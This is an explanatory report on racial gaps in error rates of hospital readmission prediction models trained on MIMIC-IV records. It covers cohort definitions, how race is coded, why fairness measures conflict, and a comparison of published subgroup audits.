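# Racial Disparities in Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV and the Sources of Subgroup Error Gaps

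## Readmission scores, the MIMIC-IV records and error rates by group

A hospital readmission is a patient's return to hospital as an inpatient soon after discharge, usually within 30 days. Many hospitals, particularly in the United States, use risk scores to estimate each patient's chance of readmission and decide who gets extra follow-up. If a score misses returning patients more often in one racial group than in another, fewer of the people in that group who need follow-up will get it. Researchers who build and check these scores often use MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital, because few hospitals open their records to outsiders.

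### Why hospitals predict readmissions

Part of the reason is that since October 2012 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has cut payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* defines a readmission as an unplanned return within 30 days, to the same or another acute care hospital, for any diagnosis. The program covers six conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. For each one, CMS divides the hospital's predicted rate of unplanned readmission by its expected rate, and a weighted average of the hospital's results determines the size of the cut.

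The cut, which CMS caps at 3 percent, then applies to base payments for all of the hospital's traditional Medicare discharges that year, including those for other conditions. Since fiscal 2019, the agency has compared each hospital with others that treat a similar share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. CMS will add sepsis to the list in fiscal 2030, according to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* fact sheet (2026).

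Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reports that 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, face a readmission penalty in fiscal 2027. That is the first year whose data include patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. The American Hospital Association (AHA) put total penalties through fiscal 2017 at nearly $1.9 billion.

However, models on MIMIC-IV usually score every adult who leaves the hospital alive, so the penalty does not apply to many of the readmissions they predict.

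### What happens to flagged and missed patients

Staff flag a patient when the predicted risk reaches a set threshold. At Duke University Health System, clinicians on the general medicine service have seen a readmission score in their work lists since November 2017 and were expected to discuss each high-risk patient with a case manager. According to *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool*, the team estimated that it could intervene in 25% of discharges, so it set the threshold to flag the riskiest quarter. The team based the threshold on staff time rather than a tolerable rate of missed patients, and the error rates followed from that choice.

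*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* describes a larger program, Kaiser Permanente Northern California's Transitions Program. Of 411,507 discharged patients, the program included 80,424, all of them at medium or high predicted risk. Follow-up of this sort can include phone calls, home visits, patient education, and checking the patient's drug list against what the patient actually takes.

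A patient who scores below the threshold goes home with the usual discharge instructions. The next few weeks can be hard. Patients often leave with new drugs they may not fully understand how to take, and some have no help at home or trouble getting a follow-up appointment, according to *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*.

How much a missed patient loses depends on whether follow-up works, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a narrative review, cites pooled studies in which better communication at discharge was associated with about 31% fewer 30-day readmissions than usual care. CTU Bern's *TARGET-READ* (2023) reports a Swiss randomized trial of 1,386 high-risk patients in which 21% of those with extra follow-up had an unplanned readmission or died within 30 days, against 19% of those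 without it. Marafino and Schuler cite an estimate from observational data that the Kaiser program prevented 1,210 readmissions a year, or one for every 33 patients treated. The trade article *Causal ML Guides Lower Risk Care Outreach* reports that when Kaiser extended follow-up to lower-risk patients in a randomized test, 7.3% returned, against 7.7% under usual care, a difference well within chance.

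The patients at highest risk may also not be the ones follow-up helps most. Steventon and Billings (2017), in *Preventing hospital readmissions*, use the term "impactibility" for how much a patient would benefit. Marafino and Schuler estimated that Kaiser could prevent as many as 4,458 readmissions a year if it chose patients by predicted benefit instead of predicted risk. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, also warn that ranking patients by risk does not identify who will benefit. It is therefore uncertain how much a missed patient loses by not getting follow-up. Misses are still the most important error to watch in a question about race, because they keep follow-up from patients who will be readmitted.

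### The MIMIC-IV records

MIMIC-IV comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prepare it for release. The current version, 3.1, covers 2008 to 2022. It includes 546,028 hospital stays by 223,452 people, plus 141,175 people who came only to the emergency department (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Many published models use the older version 2.2, which includes 431,231 stays between 2008 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

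Only 65,366 of the 223,452 hospitalized patients in the current release of MIMIC, about 29%, ever stayed in an intensive care unit (ICU). The rest were on ordinary wards. MIMIC is still known as an intensive care database because its earlier versions were.

The developers of MIMIC-IV listed everyone who had come through the emergency department or an ICU, then took their hospital records. Planned surgery followed by recovery on a ward is therefore included only if the patient also visited the emergency department or an ICU at some point.

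For a readmission model the useful tables are these:

- *patients*, with age, sex and date of death
- *admissions*, with one row per hospital stay, including race, insurance and admission type (how the stay began, for instance as an emergency or by appointment)
- *diagnoses_icd* and *procedures_icd*, with the standard ICD codes that trained coders assign for billing
- *labevents* and *prescriptions*, with test results and drugs

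To protect privacy, the developers shifted each patient's dates by a random offset specific to that patient. All of a patient's dates move by the same amount, so the number of days from discharge to the next admission is exact. Dates cannot be compared between patients, and the only indication of when a patient was in hospital is a three-year range. MIMIC-IV also does not record readmissions to other hospitals, which Medicare would count.

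Papers also use "readmission" for a return to intensive care, which is a different event from a return to hospital. Johnson and colleagues chart one patient who went to the ICU after a cardiac arrest, moved to a ward, had an operation, went back to the ICU as planned, and then went home. That stay includes an ICU readmission but no hospital readmission. The *icustays* table lists the two ICU periods under separate numbers, but the database's developers found no systematic way to tell planned returns from unexpected ones. A reader who finds an error gap in a paper on "MIMIC readmission" has to check which event the model predicted before applying the result to hospital readmission.

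### Scores and models

Researchers usually compare readmission scores by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random readmitted patient above a random patient who was not readmitted. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Clinicians can calculate the older scores by hand. The LACE index adds points for length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (the patient's other illnesses) and emergency department visits. Adisa (2026) reports in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* that its AUROC has ranged from 0.60 to 0.68 at hospitals that did not supply its original data. The HOSPITAL score is a weighted sum of seven variables, and Steventon and Billings report an AUROC above 0.70 for it on international data.

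Most of the stronger recent models for tabular hospital data use gradient-boosted trees. This method builds a few hundred small decision trees in sequence. Each tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had more than two admissions in the past year, and corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. The model adds the trees' outputs together to get the predicted risk. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used programs for this.

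On MIMIC-IV, models that use only structured data (codes, test results and other table entries, without doctors' notes) reach an AUROC of roughly 0.70 to 0.74. Adisa's XGBoost model, with 26 features and 415,231 stays, scored 0.696. Its most important feature, the number of admissions in the previous 12 months, counted for about four times as much as the next. In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained LightGBM on 422,622 stays with more than 23,000 features and got 0.743. They also cite some simpler models at 0.65 to 0.67 and an earlier structured-data result of 0.704, which rose to 0.727 when the model could read discharge summaries. The LightGBM model used about 900 times as many features as Adisa's and scored less than 0.05 higher, and the extra features may not explain all of that difference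 because the two 2026 cohorts differ somewhat. At an AUROC of 0.74, a model comparing a patient who was readmitted with one who wasn't gives the wrong patient the higher risk score about a quarter of the time.

Those figures are for hospital readmission. Najafi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.827 for return to intensive care on the older MIMIC-III database, but that figure is not a suitable benchmark for hospital readmission models.

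### One example for all the measures

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 200 of them return within 30 days. The model flags 300 patients, and 120 of those flags are correct.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of readmitted patients whom the model did not flag (80 of 200, or 40%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-readmitted patients whom the model flagged (180 of 800, or 22.5%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who were readmitted (120 of 300, or 40%). FNR and PPV happen to be equal here, but they have different denominators. FNR matters to a patient who is about to relapse, while PPV matters to a nurse who has to call the 300 flagged patients.

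AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it cannot be calculated from the table. It is the share of pairs of one readmitted patient and one other patient in which the readmitted patient has the higher score. The 200 readmitted patients and 800 others make 160,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.72 means that the readmitted patient scored higher in 115,200 of them, counting each tie as half a pair.

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed rates. Among the 300 flagged patients, 40% returned, so the model is calibrated for them as a group if their average predicted risk was also 40%. If it was 55%, the model overstated their risk. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. For example, a model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 20% would be right on average but have an AUROC of 0.5.

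At the threshold Adisa chose, the LightGBM model missed about 39% of readmitted patients, close to the rate in this example, but only 29% of its flags were correct, a smaller share than in the example. *Effectiveness of Transition Care Intervention Targeted to High-Risk Patients to Reduce Readmissions* estimates that about 30% of readmissions are truly preventable. If that share held among the 80 missed patients in the example, about 24 of their readmissions would have been preventable.

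### Unequal rates, unequal errors, unequal care

People use "disparity" for all of these, and arguments about one tend to slide into another.

Unequal readmission rates reflect differences in patients and their circumstances, not the behavior of a prediction model. *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission* (Wang and Zhu, 2021) cites a finding that Black Medicare patients were 19% more likely than White patients to be readmitted after major surgery. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the recorded outcome.

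An error gap is a difference between two groups on a stated measure of the model's performance, such as an FNR of 40% in one group and 50% in the other. Unequal care is a difference in how staff treat the groups, such as discharging one group sooner or reaching fewer of its flagged patients by phone.

Equal readmission rates, equal error rates and equal follow-up do not guarantee one another. Worse care may raise one group's readmission rate, and a model can predict that higher rate with no calibration gap while the worse care continues. A model can also miss more patients in one group even when both groups return equally often. Equal error rates do not make follow-up equal if case managers call back only half of the flagged patients in one neighborhood. An audit of a model on MIMIC-IV measures the error gap but provides little information about which patients received a call.

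### Why the measures cannot all match

When base rates differ, the choice of measure can determine whether there is a gap at all. For example, suppose the 1,000 patients above are group A, with 20% readmitted, and group B has 1,000 patients with 30% readmitted. If group B has the same FNR as group A, 40%, then 180 of its 300 readmissions are correctly flagged. If it also has the same PPV, 40%, then 450 patients are flagged in total, 270 of them incorrectly. Those 270 are among the 700 patients who were not readmitted, so group B's FPR is 38.6%, compared with 22.5% in group A. Equalizing any other pair of measures moves the difference to another measure.

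| | FNR | PPV | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Group B with A's FNR and PPV | 40% | 40% | 38.6% |
| Group B with A's FNR and FPR | 40% | 53.3% | 22.5% |
| Group B with A's PPV and FPR | 65% | 40% | 22.5% |

This is arithmetic, and better software will not remove it. With *p* for the base rate, the definitions give

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

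If two groups have the same FNR and PPV but a different *p*, their FPRs must differ unless the model never raises a false flag or never raises a correct one. These exceptions are of little practical use.

A perfectly calibrated model can still have different error rates in two groups. Suppose a model gives every patient a readmission risk of either 10% or 50%, both figures match the actual rates in each group, and staff flag everyone at 50%. In group A, 250 of 1,000 patients are flagged and 125 of them return, as do 75 of the 750 unflagged patients. In group B, 500 of 1,000 are flagged and 250 of them return, as do 50 of the 500 unflagged patients. PPV is 50% in both groups, and AUROC is 0.73 in group A and 0.74 in group B, close to the best results from structured models on MIMIC-IV. But the FNR is 37.5% in group A and 16.7% in group B.

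An auditor who compared AUROC, PPV or calibration across groups would find almost nothing wrong with this model, but comparing FNR would show that it misses readmitted patients in group A more than twice as often, and those patients go home without the extra follow-up. Both findings would be correct, and the whole difference in FNR would come from how many patients in each group the model rightly placed at high risk.

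## Choosing the patients, the outcome and the racial groups

Differences in readmission rates between racial groups can create an error gap on their own, and those rates depend partly on how the analyst builds the dataset. Before training a model, the analyst decides which hospital stays to score, which later stays count as readmissions, and which racial group each patient belongs to. Any of these decisions can remove more patients, or more readmissions, from one group than another.

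### Two cohorts from the same records

Adisa and Najafi and colleagues both started from the 431,231 stays in version 2.2 but arrived at different readmission rates.

| | Adisa | Najafi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stays kept | 415,231 | 422,622 |
| Stays removed | 16,000 | 8,609 |
| Readmission rate | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 |
| Minimum length of stay | 1 day | None |
| In-hospital deaths | Excluded | Excluded |
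| Outcome | "Unplanned" return, no rule given | Any return |
| Patient's last stay | No rule given | Kept, labelled as not readmitted |
| Split | "Chronological", 70/15/15 | By patient, 60/20/20 |

The stated inclusion rules differ only in the one-day minimum, so the larger cohort should contain all of Adisa's stays. But the minimum cannot explain the difference in readmission rates. The larger cohort's rate of 20.1% comes to about 84,900 readmissions, and Adisa's 18.0% comes to about 74,800. That is a difference of roughly 10,200 readmissions, but the cohorts differ by only 7,391 stays. Even if a readmission followed every one of those stays, about 2,800 readmissions would remain unexplained. The two papers must therefore label some of the same stays differently.

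Excluding planned readmissions would lower Adisa's readmission rate, as would removing short stays before identifying each patient's next stay. Adisa's exclusions total exactly 16,000, which is round enough to be worth checking in the published code.

### Which stays to score

The age rule removes very few stays. According to *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025), MIMIC-IV's developers had already left out anyone under 19 at their first visit. Ramadan et al. (2025) counted 8,573 in-hospital deaths among 180,640 MIMIC-IV patients, almost as many as the 8,609 stays that Najafi and colleagues removed for age and death together. A higher cutoff, such as 65, when most people join Medicare, would matter much more wherever racial groups differ in age.

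A minimum length of stay is riskier. If staff send one group home sooner, a one-day minimum excludes some of the patients they discharged too early, along with any readmissions that followed.

Patients who die in hospital cannot be readmitted, so nearly everyone excludes those stays from scoring. Analysts should find readmissions before removing these stays. Suppose a patient goes home, comes back after ten days and dies on the ward. The second stay should not be scored, but it is still a readmission for the first. An analyst who deletes fatal stays before looking for returns will label the first stay "not readmitted", and will miss more readmissions in a group with more fatal returns. Neither Adisa nor Najafi and colleagues state which step came first.

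According to MIMIC's page on the *admissions* table, the hospital sometimes opens a new account for an organ donor who has just died. The account appears as a separate stay of very short or even negative length, and a program that only looks for the next stay will wrongly count it as a readmission.

Some selection happens before the analyst sees any data. In *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied which emergency department patients in MIMIC-IV were admitted. Staff admitted men to the hospital at an estimated risk of death of 0.32%, but women only at 0.43%. The difference is small, and the paper's main results are by gender, not race, but it is a reason to treat a cohort of admitted patients as already filtered. If staff admit one racial group only when its members are sicker, that group will look sicker in every readmission dataset built on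 admissions.

### What counts as a readmission

Four of MIMIC-IV's nine admission types have "observation" in their names. Observation usually means that staff monitor a patient for a day or so while deciding whether to admit them. Medicare treats this as outpatient care, so an observation stay does not count as a readmission under the penalty program. Najafi and colleagues started from all admissions and do not mention excluding observation stays, so their cohort may include them both as stays for which the model predicts readmission and as readmissions.

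Counting observation stays as readmissions could change a racial gap without any change in patients' health. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups come back with chest pain, and staff admit 80 from one group and 60 from the other, keeping the rest under observation. The groups have 80 and 60 readmissions if only admissions count, but 100 each if observation stays are included.

Planned returns raise a similar problem. A patient who comes back for scheduled chemotherapy has not had a failed discharge, and a follow-up call would not prevent the visit. MIMIC-IV has no field for planned returns. The closest substitutes are the admission types "elective" and "surgical same day admission", which will miss some planned returns and include some returns that were not planned at discharge. Najafi and colleagues acknowledge that their label mixes planned and unplanned returns, and add that most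 stays in their data are emergency or urgent.

If one group has more planned surgery, an all-cause label raises that group's base rate. It may also make the model look better for that group, because a scheduled return can be easier to predict than a relapse.

A patient who dies at home five days after discharge gets the same "not readmitted" label as one who recovered. If the model flagged that patient, the audit counts a false positive, even though the patient was in danger. A group with more early deaths at home will therefore have a lower readmission rate and possibly a higher false positive rate.

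MIMIC-IV has the dates needed to check this. Its death dates come from hospital records and the Massachusetts death registry, and cover up to one year after a patient's last discharge (MIMIC's page on the *patients* table). It is better to keep patients who die early and repeat the audit with "readmission or death within 30 days" as the outcome, which the Swiss TARGET-READ trial used. Excluding these patients would not be a good main analysis, since nobody knows at discharge who will die.

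All these labels miss returns to other hospitals.

### Each patient's last stay

A patient's last recorded stay has no later stay to compare it with. Najafi and colleagues keep it and label it "not readmitted". PyHealth, an open-source library with ready-made prediction tasks for MIMIC, leaves it out, and so excludes every patient with only one stay. By default, PyHealth counts readmissions within 15 days rather than 30, and it leaves out stays with no diagnosis, procedure or drug codes.

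How a study treats each patient's last stay has a larger effect than any other choice here. Najafi and colleagues' cohort has 176,901 patients, so removing each patient's last stay would leave about 245,700 stays and nearly all of the readmissions, and the readmission rate would rise from 20.1% to about 35%.

Dropping each patient's last stay would raise the readmission rate more in groups whose members come less often, because those groups would lose a larger share of their stays. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) gives counts of emergency visits at the same hospital. Black patients averaged 2.9 visits each, White patients 1.9 and Asian patients 1.6. Dropping everyone's last visit would therefore remove about 35% of Black patients' visits, 51% of White patients' and 61% of Asian patients'. If 20% of visits in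 every group led to a return, the return rates would rise to about 31%, 41% and 52%. Hospital stays will have different averages, but the rates will still rise unequally wherever those averages differ by race.

Dropping each patient's last stay also uses information from the future. A nurse discharging a patient does not know whether the patient will ever return, so a model for that nurse has to score every patient being discharged.

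Keeping patients' last stays can miss a few readmissions, because a patient discharged in the final 30 days of the data may have returned after it ended. Version 2.2 covers 12 years, so under 1% of stays fall in that window if they are spread evenly.

### Dates and data splits

An analyst trains a model on one part of the data, sets the threshold on a second and measures errors on a third. All of a patient's stays should go into the same part. Najafi and colleagues did this to prevent leakage, in which information about the test patients reaches the model during training.

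Readmission data leak directly when a patient's stays are split between the training and test sets. The number of recent admissions is usually the strongest predictor, so a readmission that is the outcome in one row becomes part of an input in the next. If eight of a patient's ten stays are in the training data, the model has already been trained on that patient's illnesses and pattern of returns when it scores the other two. This advantage is larger for groups with more stays per patient, so such a split can hide or reverse an error gap.

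Many researchers prefer to train on older stays and test on newer ones, because a hospital would use the model on future patients. This is difficult in MIMIC-IV because Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates separately, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. Sorting stays by the shifted dates therefore orders patients mostly by a random number, and it can put one patient's stays in both the training and test sets.

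Only two fields indicate when a stay really took place. The "anchor year" is one shifted year for each patient, and the "anchor year group" is the real three-year range it corresponds to. In MIMIC's example, a patient has an anchor year of 2153 and a group of 2008–2010, so a stay in 2154 took place between 2009 and 2011. An analyst can use these fields to train on patients from earlier groups and test on those from later ones, removing any training stay that might fall inside the test period. The split between periods is accurate only to within about three years.

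Adisa describes the split as chronological but does not explain how the stays were ordered. The share of Black patients rises from 14.8% in the training set to 18.1% in the test set, and the share on Medicare rises from 46.3% to 51.0%. These changes are larger than a random division of patients would normally produce, so the stays were probably not ordered by MIMIC-IV's shifted dates alone. Only the code could confirm this, and until someone checks it, the test results are not evidence of how the model would perform on future patients. Some patients may also be in both the training and test sets.

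### How the records describe race

MIMIC-IV has a single field for race, which mixes race, ethnicity and national origin. A patient can be recorded as "Asian" or "Asian - Chinese", but the field has no separate place to record that someone is both Black and Hispanic. Movva and colleagues describe the entries as patients' own reports. Staff record the field again at each admission, so it can change from one stay to the next.

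Analysts usually merge dozens of race entries into White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other/Unknown, but there is no standard way to do this. Movva and colleagues put Portuguese patients with White patients, while Brown BCBI's *Dataset Demographics* puts them with Hispanic patients. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) used only three groups for the older MIMIC-III, so its "Other" includes Asian and Hispanic patients along with people who refused to answer. Its gap for "Other" therefore covers a different set of patients than the same gap in a five-group audit.

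Even in a five-group audit, the Other/Unknown group combines people whose racial group was too small to show separately with people who have no recorded race. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) reports the two separately for a set of MIMIC-III patients, with 117 listed as "Other" and 241 listed as unknown, unable to obtain or declined. If they were merged, about two-thirds of the group would have no recorded race.

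The group is also large. In Adisa's test set it has 4,119 stays, more than the Hispanic group (3,537) or the Asian group (1,966).

Some patients recorded as "Other" or unknown belong in the named groups. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, checked the records behind an "Other" category at Tufts Medical Center and found that most of its members were Asian or had no stated race. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) cites a study of 56 health care institutions in which race and ethnicity were missing especially often for Hispanic patients. Dropping all the unclear entries, as *See Me, Believe Me* (2024) does for MIMIC-III, gives cleaner groups but may remove a larger share of Hispanic patients than of White patients.

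Conflicting entries are probably less common than missing ones. Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2024) reports that 1.7% of adults who went to the same Michigan emergency department at least twice had a different race or ethnicity recorded on different visits. The rate at the Boston hospital could be higher or lower. Using the entry from each stay would put some patients in two groups. Feeney and colleagues instead used each patient's most frequent entry in MIMIC-IV, which is a sensible default, but the count should exclude "unknown" and "declined". A patient with three unknowns and two entries of "Black" would then be classified as Black.

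This rule uses all of a patient's stays, including later ones. That is fine for grouping patients in an audit, but a model that takes race as an input should use only what was on file at the time. The rule also gives patients with more stays more chances to have a known race, so the unknown group will tend to contain people who came once. This may partly explain why Najafi and colleagues found the lowest readmission rate, 15.4%, in Other/Unknown.

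### What the usual groups hide

Merging entries can also hide gaps. Movva and colleagues tested this on 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients, using 26 granular groups within four coarse ones (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White). They predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%). They evaluated two existing bedside scores and trained a logistic regression for each outcome.

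For every outcome, they measured AUROC, FPR, FNR and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how PPV changes as the model catches more of the true cases. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits. They compared the spread in each metric among the four coarse groups with the average spread among the granular groups within each coarse group.

The spread inside the coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and sometimes more than twice as large. On the precision-recall measure, the models did worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Small groups give noisy results, which could inflate the spread, so the team shrank the coarse groups to a similar average size and repeated the comparison. The spread inside the coarse groups was still larger in the same 9 combinations.

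Differences in base rates explain part of the variation in performance among granular groups. FPR, FNR and the precision-recall measure all varied with how common the outcome was in each group. AUROC also varied, but not with base rates, and the links between symptoms and outcomes differed among the groups.

The study is good evidence that equal results for "Asian" and "White" patients can hide unequal results for Korean or Brazilian patients, but it did not test 30-day readmission. It also cannot divide most White and Black patients further, because 92% of White patients' visits and 83% of Black patients' visits have only the coarse entry.

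Later work has mostly shown how few patients some racial groups contain. Feeney and colleagues applied the finer categories to MIMIC-IV's 4,579 heart ultrasound patients, but only about 115 were Asian in total. They tested models on the Tufts scans instead of MIMIC-IV. Only 27 of those scans came from Black patients, and the confidence interval for one model's accuracy in that group ran from 0% to 100%.

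Readmission prediction would have the same limit. Movva and colleagues counted 774 visits by Korean patients. If 45% of those visits led to a hospital stay, a fifth of the stays went into the test set, and 20% of the test stays were followed by readmission, the FNR would depend on about 14 readmissions. Readmission results for granular groups will require pooling predictions over many splits, and even that may not be enough for the smallest groups.

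### A specification to reproduce

These rules suit a model for planning follow-up calls.

1. Use MIMIC-IV version 2.2 for comparison with the two 2026 cohorts, then repeat on version 3.1.
2. Delete organ-donor accounts: stays of zero or negative length, and stays that begin at or after the patient's recorded death.
3. Label a stay "readmitted" if the same patient has another stay that begins after discharge and within 720 hours. Count only the types EW EMER., DIRECT EMER., URGENT and OBSERVATION ADMIT. Count returns that end in death.
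4. After labelling, keep stays by patients aged 18 or over who left alive. Remove the types AMBULATORY OBSERVATION, DIRECT OBSERVATION and EU OBSERVATION. Set no minimum length of stay.
5. Keep each patient's last stay, labelled "not readmitted" unless rule 3 applies.
6. Assign patients, not stays, at random to training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%), and publish the code and random seed.
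7. Treat unknown, declined and unable-to-obtain entries as missing. Give each patient the most frequent remaining entry, and settle ties by the most recent.
8. Use Movva and colleagues' mapping for White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian. Put all other stated entries in Other, and keep Unknown separate.
9. Publish the number of patients, stays and readmissions in each racial group after every step.
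10. Repeat the audit with three changes, one at a time: count all returns, count death within 30 days as an outcome, and use the race entry from each stay.

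## What audits of MIMIC-IV readmission models have measured

Few researchers have published racial results for a readmission model on MIMIC-IV, and their results disagree. Adisa found almost no difference between racial groups. Najafi and colleagues found an AUROC gap nearly five times as large, with the lowest AUROC for White patients, and a third team found a gap similar to Najafi's. Only Adisa published false negative rates, which matter most when a hospital decides whom to call.

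| Group | Stays, Adisa | FNR, Adisa | PPV, Adisa | AUROC, Adisa | AUROC, Najafi and colleagues | Readmission rate, Najafi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,364 | 0.386 | 0.285 | 0.689 | 0.727 | 20.2% |
| Black | 11,299 | 0.387 | 0.286 | 0.694 | 0.753 | 22.0% |
| Hispanic | 3,537 | 0.395 | 0.287 | 0.684 | 0.773 | 21.4% |
| Asian | 1,966 | 0.372 | 0.293 | 0.683 | 0.777 | 18.6% |
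| Other/Unknown | 4,119 | 0.405 | 0.289 | 0.690 | 0.779 | 15.4% |

### Error rates at one threshold

Adisa trained three models on 26 features, including age, insurance, diagnoses, medication counts and recent admissions, but no laboratory results. XGBoost ranked patients best, but Adisa ran the racial audit on LightGBM, which had an overall AUROC of 0.689 on the 62,285 test stays. Adisa set the threshold for flagging patients at a predicted risk of 0.2285 using Youden's index, which maximizes the gap between the share of readmitted patients flagged and the share of other patients flagged.

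At that threshold the model missed 38.7% of readmitted Black patients and 38.6% of readmitted White patients. If about 18% of Black patients' stays led to readmission, as in the test set overall, the difference is about two missed readmissions. Adisa reports the largest FNR gap, 0.034, between Other/Unknown and Asian patients. In a group as small as the Asian one, that is about a dozen readmissions. Adisa gives no confidence intervals for the racial groups.

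Adisa's reported precision and recall imply that the model flagged about 39% of all test stays. Duke's staff could follow up only a quarter of discharges. A hospital with that capacity would have to raise the threshold, and the model would then miss more patients in every group. Adisa's results do not show whether misses would increase equally across groups.

The model also takes race as an input. Adisa ranked the inputs using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among them. The indicator for Other/Unknown race came seventh, just above the Charlson index, a standard summary of a patient's chronic illnesses. The indicator's average contribution was still only about a sixteenth that of prior admissions.

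### What the pass marks allow

Adisa set limits in advance of 0.05 for AUROC gaps and 0.10 for FNR gaps, but the paper gives no reason for either number. A model that exceeded either limit would get "equalized odds" post-processing, which adjusts its decisions to make error rates more similar across groups. All 16 subgroups, defined by race, age, gender and insurance, stayed within the limits, so Adisa did not apply it.

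Both limits are generous. The Black group has roughly 2,000 readmissions in the test set, so a model with an FNR gap just under 0.10 would pass despite missing about 200 more of them than it would at the White rate. The best and worst of Adisa's three models differ by only 0.021 in AUROC. A model could pass even if one group's AUROC fell by more than twice as much as it would from replacing XGBoost with logistic regression. A better limit would be based on how many extra missed patients a hospital is prepared to accept in one group.

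Adisa also calls the racial gaps much smaller than those in commercial risk tools, citing the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. That study examined a score that used health spending as a proxy for health needs and compared how sick Black and White patients were at the same score. Its result is in different units from an AUROC or FNR gap, so their sizes can't be compared.

The largest AUROC gap in the audit, 0.030, was between insurance groups. The model did worst for Medicaid patients (0.678) and best for a small group with "other" insurance (0.708). It missed 40.5% of readmitted Medicaid patients. Adisa attributes the gap to "payer-complexity confounding rather than algorithmic bias", presumably meaning that Medicaid patients have more complicated illnesses and circumstances, which make their readmissions harder to predict.

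That may be right, but Adisa did not test it. One test would be to compare Medicaid patients with privately insured patients of similar age, illness and admission history, and see whether the gap remained. Even if it disappeared, the model would still miss the same Medicaid patients, so the explanation would help a hospital choose a remedy but would not rule out the need for one.

The same argument could apply to the racial results, though Adisa does not use it there. Differences in patient mix can hide a gap as well as create one, so a small gap between Black and White patients does not rule out a larger one among similar patients. Insurance and race are also related. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Medicaid covered 31% of Black patients' hospital stays in Maryland but only 14% of White patients'. If the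 Boston hospital has a similar pattern, dismissing an insurance gap means overlooking a problem that affects Black patients more.

### Wider gaps in two other audits

Najafi and colleagues tested their LightGBM model on 85,040 stays. AUROC ranged from 0.727 for White patients to 0.779 for Other/Unknown, a gap of 0.052.

They describe performance as stable across race and not lower for racial minorities. They are right that it is not lower for minorities, but whether it is stable depends on the definition, since a gap of 0.052 would have exceeded Adisa's limit and triggered a correction.

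The team warns that error rates at a fixed threshold differ between groups, but the paper does not report those rates, including the false negative rate (FNR) by race. The team had everything needed to calculate FNR by race. They had already set a threshold on the validation data by maximizing balanced accuracy, which is equivalent to maximizing Youden's index.

AUROC cannot replace the missing figures. A group's AUROC measures how well the model ranks its readmitted patients above others in the same group, but hospital staff use one list of all patients. If a model gave every Black patient a risk five points too low, their AUROC would stay the same because their order would not change, but more of those who returned would fall below the threshold. The low AUROC for White patients is therefore not evidence that the model misses them most often.

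A third audit comes from a benchmark of foundation models, which learn general patterns from large numbers of patient records before being adapted to a particular prediction. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these with the best of four conventional models. The models predicted any return to hospital within 30 days, excluding returns on the day of discharge, and each was tested on at most 50,000 stays.

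The racial gap in AUROC varied far more between the two hospitals than among the seven models. On MIMIC-IV, the gap was between 0.052 and 0.066 for all seven. On records from Columbia University's medical center in New York, the same seven methods had gaps between 0.002 and 0.022. Race is missing for 62% of Columbia's patients, which weakens the comparison, but the difference is large.

The size of the racial gap also depended on the outcome being predicted. When the foundation models predicted death in hospital on MIMIC-IV, no racial gap was above 0.019. For readmission on MIMIC-IV, the foundation models were not generally fairer than the conventional model, whose gap of 0.058 was in the middle of the range and whose AUROC of 0.750 was the best. This result is an exception to Jeanselme and colleagues' conclusion that foundation models are generally fairer than conventional ones.

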